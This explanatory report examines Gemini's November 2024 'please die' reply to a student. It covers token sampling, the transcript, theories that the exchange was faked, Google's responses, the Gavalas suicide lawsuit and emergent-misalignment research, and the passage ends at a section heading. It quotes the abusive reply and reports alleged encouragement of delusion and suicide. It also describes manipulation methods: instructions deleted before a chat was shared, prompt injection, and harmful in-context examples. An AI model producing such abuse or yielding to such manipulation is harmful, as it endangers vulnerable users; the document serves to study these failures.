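# Gemini's "please die" message to a student, November 2024

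## What happened, and how does a chatbot produce its replies?

On 13 November 2024 Gemini, Google's chatbot, answered a homework question with a paragraph of abuse that ended "Please die. Please." The user was Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, who was working through questions about the difficulties of ageing adults with his sister Sumedha next to him, as CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Gemini told him, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed," and then called him a burden on society and a stain on the universe. Reddy told CBS that he had done nothing to provoke it. His sister posted the exchange on Reddit under the title "Gemini told my brother to DIE", according to Information Age, an Australian technology news site. She included screenshots and a link to the conversation, which had about 20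 prompts, as Morales noted in *Gemini AI tells the user to die*.

### Gemini in late 2024

Gemini is the name of both a family of language models and the app through which the public talks to them. Google launched the app in March 2023 as an experiment called Bard and renamed it in February 2024. By the autumn it was a mass product. In July, *Gemini’s big upgrade* (Subramanya, 2024) announced that the free version would run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, in more than 40 languages and over 230 countries and territories. Paying subscribers had a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google was still expanding access in the week of the incident, opening the app to teenagers with school accounts on 12 November and releasing an iPhone version on 14 November (Google, *Release updates*).

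Which model wrote the reply is less certain than most retellings suggest. The shared page of the conversation, Google's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults* (2024), shows the date but not the model. MSPoweruser, in *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die*, wrote that the chatbot "seems to be" running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Google does not appear to have confirmed this. It is a reasonable guess because every free account had used that model since July, though a subscriber could have been using 1.5 Pro. Google moved the app to Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and kept the 1.5 models available for only a few more weeks.

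### From the conversation to the next word

The same procedure produced both the useful answers Reddy got that day and the abusive one. A large language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google Cloud's *Experiment with parameter values*, a developer guide from September 2024, puts a token at about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. When the user sends a message, the app passes the model its context, which is all the text the model can use when it writes the reply. The context includes the new message and the earlier turns on both sides. *An overview of the Gemini app*, which Google executives Manyika and Hsiao last updated in July 2024, explains that the app also draws on Google Search and connected services, so the context may include text that the user never typed.

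The free version of Gemini could take in 32,000 tokens at once, around 50 pages. Reddy's conversation was only a few thousand words long, so when the model replied to the last question, its input was still the whole conversation, including several pasted quiz items on the abuse and neglect of old people.

From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. A high score marks a token that fits well as the next piece of text. Scores can be any number, positive or negative, so a further step converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The formula for this step is the softmax, here in the version that *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) sets out:

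$$P(v_i \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

In the formula, x is the context, v_i is one token in the vocabulary, z_i is that token's score, and T is a setting called the temperature. The sum in the denominator covers the whole vocabulary. Since e raised to any power is positive, every token gets a probability above zero, however badly it fits the context.

The software then picks one token at random, using the probabilities as weights, a step called sampling. It adds that token to the context, the model computes new scores, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a marker for the end of the reply. The hostile reply is 60 words long, or roughly 75 to 100 tokens by Google's rule of thumb. Each token affects the choice of later ones because it becomes part of the context. After an opening such as "This is for you, human", a plain "True" or "False" is a much less natural continuation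 than it was at the start of the reply.

The usual reason for choosing tokens partly by chance, given by Manyika and Hsiao, is that a model that always took the most probable one would write dull text. After "peanut butter and", a trained model rates "jelly" far above "shoelace", but developers let it sometimes pick a reasonable alternative such as "banana". The same prompt can therefore get different replies. Too much randomness is also a problem. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the top-p cut-off, found that the texts to which models give the highest scores tend to be repetitive and awkward, while text sampled from the full list of probabilities is "incoherent and almost unrelated to the context". Each bad token is very improbable, but there are a great many of them, and a long text gives the software many chances to pick one.

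Developers limit the randomness mainly with two settings. One is the temperature in the formula above. A low temperature widens the gaps between probabilities, so the most likely token is chosen more often, and a high one narrows them. The formula is undefined at zero, so at that setting the software just takes the most likely token. The 2024 paper on language confusion, which deals with models that slip into the wrong language, gives an example in which the candidates for the next token are "fox" (0.418), "dog" (0.241), "cube" (0.179) and the Chinese word for fox (0.162), which would be a mistake in an English sentence. If these are the probabilities at a temperature of 1 and there are no other candidates, the softmax gives the following at other temperatures.

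| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| cube | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Chinese word for fox | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Changing the temperature makes the mistake more or less likely, but no temperature above zero rules it out. The top-p cut-off can rule it out, because it keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p and discards the rest before the draw. With p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the probabilities of the three English words add up to only 0.84, so the Chinese word stays in. At a temperature of 0.5 they add up to 0.91, so the Chinese word is discarded. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that the size of the set changes from step to step, shrinking where one continuation dominates and growing where many are plausible.

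The order of the two operations matters more than it might seem. In the example, temperature comes first and so affects which tokens survive. Google's guide for developers describes the cut-offs first and the temperature afterwards, and in that order a high temperature cannot bring back a token that the cut-off has already removed. The same guide gives 1.5 Flash a default temperature of 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 2. Those are the values for developers who build on the model, and the consumer app may have used others. (Outsiders can no longer adjust these settings on Google's newest models: from Gemini 3.6 Flash onwards, Google ignores any temperature or top-p value that a developer sends.)

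### Where the probabilities come from

So far the scores have come from nowhere. They come from training, and chatbots like Gemini go through two stages of it.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and adjusts it step by step so that it gives more probability to the token that came next. Manyika and Hsiao write that Google took this text from publicly available sources and filtered out material likely to lead to replies that break its policies. After this stage, the model continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or a quarrel. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models acquire a character, describes this as an ability to play different characters by predicting what each might say.

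The second stage is safety training, which Google includes under the broader term post-training. It makes harmful replies less likely and helpful ones more likely. In Google's account, it has two main parts. First, the model trains on excellent answers that experts have written or reviewed. Then people compare two or more answers and rate which they prefer, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the chatbot's model trains to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Manyika and Hsiao say the rating data sometimes deliberately includes offensive text so that the model learns to recognise and avoid it.

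By default, the model plays a polite and helpful character, the assistant persona, though it could play many others. *The Assistant Axis* compared the internal activity of several models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, while they played many different roles. The largest single difference between roles lined up with how close each one was to the standard assistant, and a model could drift away from the assistant. In one of the paper's cases, the drift ended with the model encouraging a user's suicidal thoughts. That model was not Gemini, and a slow drift is different from a sudden outburst, so the case is only evidence that a model can in principle depart from the persona.

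Both stages act on the scores. Safety training presumably made a paragraph like the one Reddy received extremely improbable in a homework session, but the softmax gives even such tokens a probability above zero, and only the cut-off reduces it to zero. Manyika and Hsiao list "false negatives", inappropriate replies that appear despite Google's guidelines, among the app's known limitations. They also warn that Gemini may seem to have opinions or emotions, because it was trained on the language people use to describe their own.

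### The check after the writing

An output filter is a separate program that checks what the model has written and can block it before or while the user sees it. Safety training instead changes what the model is likely to write. According to Manyika and Hsiao, the model in the 2024 Gemini app produced several drafts for each prompt. A safety check compared each draft with Google's policies, and the app ranked the drafts that passed and showed the user the best one.

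If the app worked that way on 13 November, at least one draft contained the abuse and the safety check let it through. The ranking, which is supposed to favour quality, then put that draft above the others, unless they were just as bad or the check had removed them. Producing several drafts makes an odd reply more likely to occur, but it also gives the app alternatives to choose from. A single stray word therefore seems unlikely to be the full explanation, although this does not show which part failed.

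### Where a hostile reply could arise

Several parts of this process could have contributed to the message. Something in the conversation, visible or not, may have made hostile words far more probable than they would normally be after a quiz question. If the context was harmless, sampling may have happened to pick an improbable token, and the rest of the reply followed from it. A serving fault, meaning an error in the hardware or software that runs the model, might also have corrupted the scores or picked the wrong token, even if the model itself was sound. In any of these cases, the training data probably played a part, since a model trained without any abuse of this kind would be unlikely to produce it so fluently. The safeguards also failed to stop the message, whatever caused it.

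These explanations can be true together. For instance, a random draw can produce an unlucky token only if the training and the context gave that token some probability and the cut-off did not remove it. Google never published a cause, so the evidence for each explanation has to come from the transcript, the company's few statements and what researchers know about other models.

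## What does the transcript show, and was it genuine?

The main evidence is the shared conversation. Google deletes public links to chats after six months by default, but a saved copy of Google's page preserves all 20 prompts and replies. The page is dated 13 November 2024, which is when the user created the link, so Gemini may have written the hostile reply slightly earlier.

### Nineteen ordinary answers

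The first eight prompts are for short-essay coursework. Reddy began with a question about how older adults can make their income last after retirement, and how social workers can help at the "micro, mezzo, and macro" levels (roughly individuals, groups and public policy). He pasted in several paragraphs of text and told Gemini to restate them in lay terms. In two follow-up prompts, he had Gemini turn the resulting list into paragraphs and work the three technical terms back in. The fourth prompt moved on to financial exploitation, with a case about a contractor who took half the money upfront and never started the job. In the next four, one of which reads only "add more", Reddy had Gemini rewrite or lengthen its answer.

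From the ninth prompt onwards he mixed quiz questions with requests for definitions and short essays.

| Prompt | What Reddy entered | Gemini's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Multiple choice, no number: types of psychological or emotional abuse | Chose the option on financial misuse |
| 10 | Define self-esteem, for a gerontology course | Three-paragraph definition |
| 11 | Question 5, true or false: a description of a federal benefit for older adults | False |
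| 12 | Ways to prevent and detect abuse, with a long pasted text | Short essay |
| 13 | Question 7, multiple choice: types of neglect | Chose the option on neglect |
| 14 | How memory changes over time and affects longevity | Short essay |
| 15 | Question 9, true or false: abuse by paid caregivers is not a serious problem | False |
| 16 | Question 10, multiple choice: examples of physical abuse | Chose the option on hitting and shaking |
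| 17 | Question 11, true or false: a definition of cognitive capacity | True |
| 18 | Question 13, multiple choice: types of financial abuse | Chose the option on financial misuse |
| 19 | The difference between selective, divided and sustained attention | Three one-sentence definitions |
| 20 | Questions 15 and 16, both true or false | The hostile reply |

The ninth answer is wrong, because the list also included harassment and intimidation, but it is as polite as the rest. In the visible conversation, Reddy never insults Gemini, asks it to play a role or asks it to write something abusive.

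Some details look like real, unedited coursework. The question on physical abuse lists the same option twice. The text that Reddy pasted into the twelfth prompt includes the clause "while I cannot personally feel emotions", so at least part of it probably came from a chatbot. A hoaxer would be unlikely to invent such details, but he could have used his own homework as the setting.

### The last prompt and the reply

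The last prompt consists only of two quiz items. The first is a statement that nearly 10 million children in the United States live in a household headed by a grandparent, and that around 20% of them are growing up without their parents in the home. It is followed by "Question 15 options:" and "TrueFalse", written as one word. The second item begins with "Question 16 (1 point)", the word "Listen" and some blank space, followed by the statement: "As adults begin to age their social network begins to expand." The prompt ends with "Question 16 options:" and another "TrueFalse".

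Press accounts tended to leave out the second half of the final prompt. Sciencing's *The Chilling Threat Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Told A Student* describes a question about children in "grandparent headed households", and Information Age's *Please die* says Reddy raised the subject of parentless households. Readers of the shared page had to expand the prompt to see all of it, which may explain the omission. The missing text matters to any explanation that looks for a cause in the conversation, because the last statement Gemini processed was about the social networks of ageing adults, not about children, and the full prompt was more awkward than a plain question. It was also the only one of the 20 prompts to contain two quiz questions, a point value or the word "Listen".

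The reply is ten short sentences. It opens by addressing the reader as "human" and adds "You and only you". The third sentence denies that the reader is special, important or needed. The next five begin "You are a", and the last four of these describe the reader as something harmful "on" society, the earth, the landscape and the universe in turn. The final two sentences are "Please die" and "Please".

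Every earlier quiz answer gave the chosen option or a true-or-false verdict in its first sentence. The "please die" message contains neither and, as Sciencing noted, does not refer to any earlier prompt. It is also not a refusal, which would normally be a stock sentence about what the chatbot cannot discuss. Its grammar is faultless, unlike the incoherent text that too much randomness produces. The subject of elder abuse, or the appearance of cheating, may have influenced the model, but the visible text contains no request for a reply like this.

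### Claims of forgery

Many people who saw the exchange thought it was fake. Readers commenting on Morales's article suggested two easy ways to fake such an exchange. A user can open the browser's developer tools, replace the text of any answer on the screen and take a screenshot. The user can also ask Gemini to fix the typos in an abusive sentence and return only the corrected version, then crop out the request.

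Either trick could produce the screenshots, but neither explains the link. Changes made in a browser do not reach Google's servers, and a request to fix typos would appear in the shared chat. According to Google's help page as of May 2024, a shared page shows the chat as it stood when the user created the link. Other people could also continue the conversation in their own accounts, and one got further hostile drafts on 15 November, according to PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm*. The message was therefore part of a stored Gemini conversation.

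The app had a built-in tool for changing replies, which Li described in *Gemini now lets you tune and modify responses with a prompt*. A user selected part of an answer and typed an instruction for rewriting it. In principle, Reddy could have used it to turn an ordinary "False" into abuse. But the tool could refuse instructions that broke Google's rules on prohibited use, and it labelled the result as a draft modified by the user. The saved transcript has no such label, which is some evidence that the reply wasn't changed this way, but Li saw the label in the app and it may not have carried over to shared pages.

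Morales's readers also suggested that Reddy had asked Gemini for an example of verbal abuse, received this reply, and left the request out of his screenshots. One reader pointed out that there is no Question 14. The full transcript makes this theory less persuasive. The question about types of attention comes exactly where Question 14 should be, and unnumbered questions also fill the places of Questions 6 and 8. Only Question 12 has nothing in its place. The quiz uses the same four options throughout (neglect, financial misuse, intimidation and physical violence), and the transcript already has one question for each, so there is no obvious gap for another question about verbal abuse.

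### The word "Listen"

Another theory was that Reddy had given Gemini an audio file with hidden instructions. A commenter under Morales's article called the word "Listen" a "smoking gun" for a recording that did not appear in the transcript, but conceded that Gemini's web interface offered no way to check. For this to work, the app would have had to accept the audio, leave only the word "Listen" as a trace of it on the shared page, and then follow instructions that its safety training should have made it refuse.

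A simpler explanation is that "Listen" was a button label copied along with the quiz text. Many universities run their quizzes in Brightspace, a course system made by D2L, which can include a tool that reads text aloud. According to a Kutztown University help page, each quiz question has a "Listen" icon for hearing the question and its options. ReadSpeaker, which makes the tool, confirms this in *Text-to-Speech Solution for Brightspace LMS*. Copying part of a web page often copies its button labels too.

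This would also explain why the word appears only once. In his earlier prompts, Reddy copied one question at a time, apparently starting below its heading. In the last one, he selected text from Question 15 into Question 16, which included Question 16's heading, point value and button. It is not known which course system Reddy's university used, but the word's position fits a read-aloud button very well.

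The word "Listen" could still have had some effect as text. When one of Morales's readers typed it into Gemini, Gemini seemed to try to connect to YouTube Music. The reader added that such replies normally look quite different, with embedded links to things to play, and Reddy's transcript has none.

### Hidden instructions

The instructions could also have come from outside the chat. MSPoweruser mentioned two possible sources, a Gem and a Google Docs file. A Gem is a customised version of Gemini that follows its own saved instructions in every conversation. The Gem explanation was attractive because Google happened to start letting paying subscribers upload files when creating a Gem on the date of the shared link. Someone could have written a Gem to behave normally until a certain question and then produce the abuse.

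Google's sharing rules are evidence against the use of a Gem. According to a later, undated version of Google's help page, a shared chat made with a Gem includes the Gem's name, and other people cannot continue it. Reddy's transcript shows no Gem name, and other people could continue it. If those rules already applied in November 2024, they nearly rule out a Gem.

The evidence against a Google Docs file is weaker. In May 2024 Google did not let users share a chat if any part of it had been generated using Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Docs. If that rule still applied at the time of the incident, the shared link shows that Gemini had not drawn on a document. But the later version of the help page omits the rule, so Google may have dropped it by then. The only other evidence is that no visible prompt refers to a document and the final prompt gave Gemini no reason to open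 one.

Some users suggested that the message came from a prompt injection, which would not have required the student's involvement. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that a model will read, and the model treats it as an instruction. The quiz page would be the natural place for it here, because Reddy was copying from it directly. The copied text contains no visible instruction, though a saved copy might not preserve invisible characters. There is no evidence for an injection, and a gerontology quiz would be a strange place to plant one.

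### Deleted turns

A more serious objection came from Giuseppe Liguori, technical chief of a search-optimisation software company. In SEOZoom's *Gemini AI*, he reported a flaw that let users remove parts of a conversation before sharing it. He told Gemini to give a false answer and adopt an aggressive tone, deleted those instructions and then shared the chat. The shared page showed Gemini naming Pippo Baudo, an Italian television presenter, as president of Italy and then wishing death on human beings, with no sign of Liguori's instructions.

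According to Google's help page, users could delete part of a chat from their activity log, so a hoaxer might have been able to remove an instruction from the transcript. Deleting part of a chat after sharing it also deleted the link, so the hoaxer would have had to delete the instruction before sharing. The quiz numbers don't rule this out, because a single instruction just before the last prompt would have been enough, and removing it would have left no gap in the numbering.

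The link is therefore good evidence that Gemini wrote the words, but not that the visible conversation included all of Gemini's input. Liguori showed that such a hoax was possible but had no evidence that Reddy carried one out. His main argument was that such a specific and hostile message was unlikely to be a random error, which assumes the point in dispute. SEOZoom also objected that nothing proves the reply was spontaneous, but this is true of almost any chatbot conversation that a user shares.

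Reddy's denial and his sister's presence count against this. The family also reported the message to Google, as Morales noted. That would have been risky for hoaxers, because Google could presumably check its records of the session.

Google's reaction also suggests that the failure was genuine. It told CBS News that the reply had broken its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. If Google had found an instruction to write the message in its records, it would have had an obvious reason to say so, and it does not appear to have done so, though this is an argument from silence. Google also told Information Age that the incident appeared to be "specific to this conversation", which would also be true if the conversation had contained a hidden instruction.

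Outside checks add little to the evidence. The fact-checking site Snopes looked into the story on 19 November, and CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks, lists Snopes's verdict as "credible". *Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, is worded more cautiously, with "allegedly" in its title. Software classified the event as unintentional, and the entry relies on two news reports and the shared link.

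The first version of the CBS story did not mention manipulation. The updated version reported that Google had not responded to specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such a reply. Gemini almost certainly wrote the message, and Reddy probably did nothing to prompt it, but only Google's records could rule out a deleted instruction.

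## How did Google respond, and what followed?

Google made two short statements about the message, one to CBS News and one on X. It said in both that the message broke its rules, but it described the failure differently and made different commitments in each.

### Two statements

Google told CBS News that large language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this message was an example. It said the reply violated its policies and that it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring".

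In its post on X, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google wrote that Gemini "should not respond this way" and that this seemed to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". It was working to disable "further sharing or continuation of this conversation" while it kept investigating. Google also referred to "these responses", in the plural. Another user had continued the shared chat by 15 November and got more hostile drafts, which Google may also have had in mind.

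Google's statement to CBS makes the larger claim, since it implies that the company had already acted to prevent similar outputs in general. That would have required changing Gemini or the checks around it, for instance with more safety training or a stricter output filter. Google did not say what it had changed, or how close a reply had to be to the original message to count as similar. The change could be anything from a block on a few phrases in the message to a retrained model, and nobody outside Google could tell which it was.

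Google's commitment on X is narrower and easier to check. Disabling the chat would stop people from getting more abuse out of that conversation, but it wouldn't protect a user whose own homework session went wrong in the same way. Google also promised in the post to investigate further, but not to publish the result. Both statements may describe the same measure. If the "action" Google mentioned to CBS was only disabling this chat, its claim to have prevented similar outputs was much weaker than it sounds.

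The two statements also suggest different causes. If the message was the kind of nonsense language models occasionally produce, it could have appeared in almost any chat. If the failure was specific to this conversation, something in it probably made the message more likely. Preventing the chat from continuing makes more sense in the second case, since the next reply from the same context might be just as bad. But these are press statements, probably written in a hurry, and "isolated" may only mean that Google knew of no similar reports.

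Disabling the chat also made the cause harder to find. While the link worked, other people could continue the conversation from the context that had produced the abuse. Afterward, they could only type Reddy's prompts into a new chat, where Gemini would write new answers and the context would therefore be different.

Google does not appear to have published a cause or described the fix since then. Tom's Guide listed three possibilities that unnamed experts had raised (a misreading of the user's input, a failure of content filtering and an anomaly in the training data), but this was speculation. Google had said more about an earlier failure in 2024, when its AI answers to health queries recommended eating at least one small rock a day. According to CBS News, Google said it had limited the use of satirical and humorous sites in those answers and removed some of the results that had gone viral.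 Google published no technical post-mortem on the message to Reddy of the kind that some other AI companies have produced after strange outputs.

### The family's answer

The Reddys objected to the word "non-sensical". The reply had nothing to do with the quiz questions, so the word is partly accurate, but the sentences are clear and address the reader directly. Sumedha Reddy told CBS News that people who understood the technology had offered many theories, and that some had said such things happen all the time. To her, the message stood out for its malice and because it seemed aimed at the person reading it.

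Her main concern was who else might have received the message. Her brother had her support at that moment, but she said that for someone who was alone and already thinking about self-harm, such a message "could really put them over the edge". This concern holds whatever the cause was, since even a random failure could have reached a vulnerable user as easily as it reached her brother, and Gemini had a very large number of users. However, there is no evidence that the message led anyone to harm themselves.

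Vidhay Reddy also argued that a person who threatened someone might face consequences, and that technology companies should be accountable for incidents like this one. The comparison is imperfect because the law on threats usually depends on the speaker's state of mind, and no one at Google wrote the message or read it before it appeared. A claim against the company would more naturally rest on negligence or a defective product, and it would need a more serious injury than a bad fright. A Florida father brought a case of that kind against Google in March 2026.

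### The Gavalas lawsuit

Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, over the death of his son Jonathan, who died by suicide in October 2025 at 36. The case is the first of its kind over Gemini, as O'Brien reported in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (2026). Google had already been sued over a chatbot-related death. The 2024 CBS News story about Reddy mentions a Florida mother's suit against Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Some accounts therefore wrongly call the Gavalas case the first such suit to name Google.

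The complaint mainly claims negligence and defective design, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. Jonathan Gavalas started using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans. Within days, the family's lawyers say, the conversations became something like a romance. He came to believe that Gemini was conscious and that he had to free it. The complaint alleges that the chatbot built up these delusions, sent him on violent "missions" and encouraged his suicide. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes the complaint's central allegation, that Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction". The family attributes it to a design meant to "never break character" and to keep users engaged through emotional dependency.

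The message to Reddy is used in the dispute as evidence of what Google knew. The suit alleges that Google promotes Gemini as safe despite knowing the risks, according to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. Landes's *Father Sues Google, Claiming Gemini Replaced Reality for Son* makes the link to November 2024 explicit. It says that Gemini had told a student to die, Google had acknowledged the violation and claimed to have acted, and less than a year later the same product was allegedly coaching a user towards suicide. Landes does not quote the complaint on this point, so it is unclear how much of the argument is the family's and how much is his own.

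The argument has some force. After November 2024, Google could hardly say it didn't know Gemini might urge a user to die despite its safeguards, and it had told the public that it had dealt with the problem. But knowing about that failure is different from knowing about the other, and the two have little in common apart from the subject of death.

Reddy received a single abusive message after 19 ordinary answers, and it immediately alarmed him and his sister. Gavalas's conversations went on for about seven weeks, and Gemini's tone was affectionate rather than contemptuous. If the complaint is accurate, earlier exchanges full of his delusion shaped Gemini's replies, which then strengthened the delusion. A filter or a stranger could recognise the message to Reddy as harmful without any context, but many of the replies to Gavalas might have looked harmless to someone who had not read what came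 before.

The message to Reddy fits poorly with the complaint's theory that Google built Gemini never to break character and to make users emotionally dependent. A chatbot built that way would not suddenly abandon its helpful persona to insult a student, and insults are a poor way to create dependence. The message therefore gives little support to the claim of defective design, even if it helps to show that Google had some warning. The models were also different. Gavalas used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Reddy was probably using 1.5 Flash, which Google had since retired from the app.

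The safeguards also seem to have failed in different ways. In Reddy's case, the app's checks let the message through. In the Gavalas case, IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that, according to the complaint, Google's systems put 38 "sensitive query" flags on the account but no human reviewed the conversations. The complaint also says that "no self-harm detection was triggered", which seems to conflict with the flags unless they were only labels that triggered no action. The family wants the court to make Google shut conversations down automatically when self-harm content triggers a flag, and refer crises to human reviewers. Neither measure would have helped Reddy unless the checks had first recognised the message as harmful. The suit also seeks a ban on romantic "soulmate" framing and on invented stories tied to real places, neither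 of which is relevant to his case.

Google denies that it designed Gemini to do harm. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, it offered its sympathies and said that Gemini had made clear it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* reports that a spokesperson described the exchanges as fantasy role-playing. Google's written statement does not mention the November 2024 message, but its position is similar to the one Google took then. It says that Google's models "generally perform well" in such conversations, "but unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told O'Brien that this was the sort of thing to say about a bad recipe. The Reddys had objected to Google's word "non-sensical" for much the same reason.

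The court has not yet tested any of this. AI Law Wiki recorded no answer or motion from Google as of April 2026. Google has since asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch. Google argues that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis line several times, including in one of their last exchanges. It also argues that when Gemini once tried to end the conversation for his safety, he told it that it had misunderstood him. The judge had not ruled when Beck's article appeared, and no ruling seems to have been reported since.

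### What Alphabet told investors

The message is one of the opening examples in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether companies' risk disclosures cover the harms that AI systems later cause. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements.

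The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Two of Anthropic's Claude models sorted the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, toxic content and loss of privacy. A human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages and agreed closely with the main model. For each incident, the researchers then looked at whether the company had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report. They could do this for only 1,901 incidents, mainly because most of the others did not involve a company registered with the Commission.

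| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They also rarely learned from their own incidents. When a company began to mention a new type of risk, it had been involved in an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most of the new warnings came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies started to mention AI risks at about the same time.

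The message to Reddy belongs in the first row of the table, as a case of toxic content. Alphabet had already warned in its annual report of 31 January 2024 that its work on AI "may give rise to risks related to harmful content", along with inaccuracies, discrimination and several other problems. In its next annual report, published on 5 February 2025, twelve weeks after the message, it left the warning about harmful content unchanged and added "violation of rights of publicity" to the list. Allmendinger and colleagues call this an unspecific revision, because the text changed without adding information about the type of risk in question. Of the 845 incidents in the first row, 44% led to an unspecific revision and 45% to no change in the passage.

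"Already disclosed" is a generous description of the warning, since "harmful content" could cover almost anything offensive or dangerous that a Google product might generate. When the researchers checked a sample of their matches, only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents in it had a passage describing the harm for the same kind of system. Still, Alphabet's silence about the message is not suspicious in itself, because one chatbot reply was unlikely to matter to investors in a company of that size. The study notes that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred, but it does not accuse Alphabet of having done so.

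In its January 2024 report, ten months before Reddy's homework session, Alphabet told investors that its AI might produce harmful content and that it might be unable to "identify or resolve all AI-related issues" before they arose. This is arguably better evidence of Google's general awareness than the message itself. But a sentence that covers everything from defamation to cybersecurity does not show that Google understood the danger to a person in Gavalas's position.

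The report presents these risks mainly as risks to Alphabet, through lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation. The study records the harm to Reddy as psychological, citing his remark that the message scared him "for more than a day". Such harm has no obvious place in a filing for investors unless it also hurts the company. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should also have to disclose risks to the people their systems affect. Existing rules on reporting incidents would not necessarily lead to such disclosure. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

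## Could the conversation have steered the model towards hostility?

If the message was "specific to this conversation", as Google wrote on X, the four main possible causes are the subject of elder abuse, the signs of cheating, the garbled last prompt and the length of the conversation. The timing of the hostility and the content of the reply should differ depending on the cause, so the transcript can provide evidence for or against each one.

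### The subject of elder abuse

A conversation that discusses abuse repeatedly, as the one on Google's shared page does, should make abusive language somewhat more likely. Three of the four multiple-choice questions listed threats and verbal intimidation among the options. The text that Reddy pasted into the twelfth prompt described emotional abuse as "insulting, humiliating, or threatening", a description that also fits the hostile reply fairly well.

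A commenter in *Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a short thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested more specifically that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse. This would explain why the reply reads like a prepared speech unrelated to the question. But no prompt asked for an example, and a chatbot would normally say that it was giving one.

Gemini politely answered all the prompts that dealt most directly with abuse, and the last two prompts did not mention it. If the subject had caused the hostility, the hostile reply should have come at or just after the most direct prompts. The reply does echo some of Gemini's earlier vocabulary. The words "burden" and "resources" appear in both, and Gemini had written earlier that low self-esteem can lead to feelings of "worthlessness". These are common words, though, and some overlap is likely in a conversation of several thousand words.

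Research on a later Gemini model also suggests that grim material alone has little effect. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model that has seen examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers first noticed this after retraining models on such examples, but examples in the context can have the same effect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether it matters how the examples are presented. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as earlier answers in a series of questions and answers that the model had to continue, or as documents to consult.

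The researchers then asked 64 other questions, repeating the test with ten different sets of advice on each subject. Another model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment. When the advice appeared as documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. When it appeared as earlier answers, the rate was 30 percentage points higher for finance and almost 32 points higher for sports. In one case, with the reckless advice as earlier answers, the model told a user who felt isolated after moving abroad to cut off their social support.

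A follow-up experiment varied the content and the instruction separately, using only questions unrelated to money, danger or health. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Text in the context | Instruction to continue its pattern? | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice | No | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Harmful advice | Yes | 54.3 | 54.3 |
| Safe advice of the same length | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |
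| Safe advice of the same length | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Reddy's conversation is closest to the first row. He pasted the descriptions of abuse as material for Gemini to classify, and the only behaviour for the model to continue was its own polite question-answering. The comparison is limited because Gemini 3.1 Pro is several generations newer than the model Reddy used. Liu and colleagues found no such effect in GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so results do not transfer reliably even between models of the same period. They also measured bad advice rather than insults. Most importantly, an experiment of this size could not detect a rise in probability from one in a billion to one in a million, and a rise that small might be enough to explain the message.

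### The appearance of cheating

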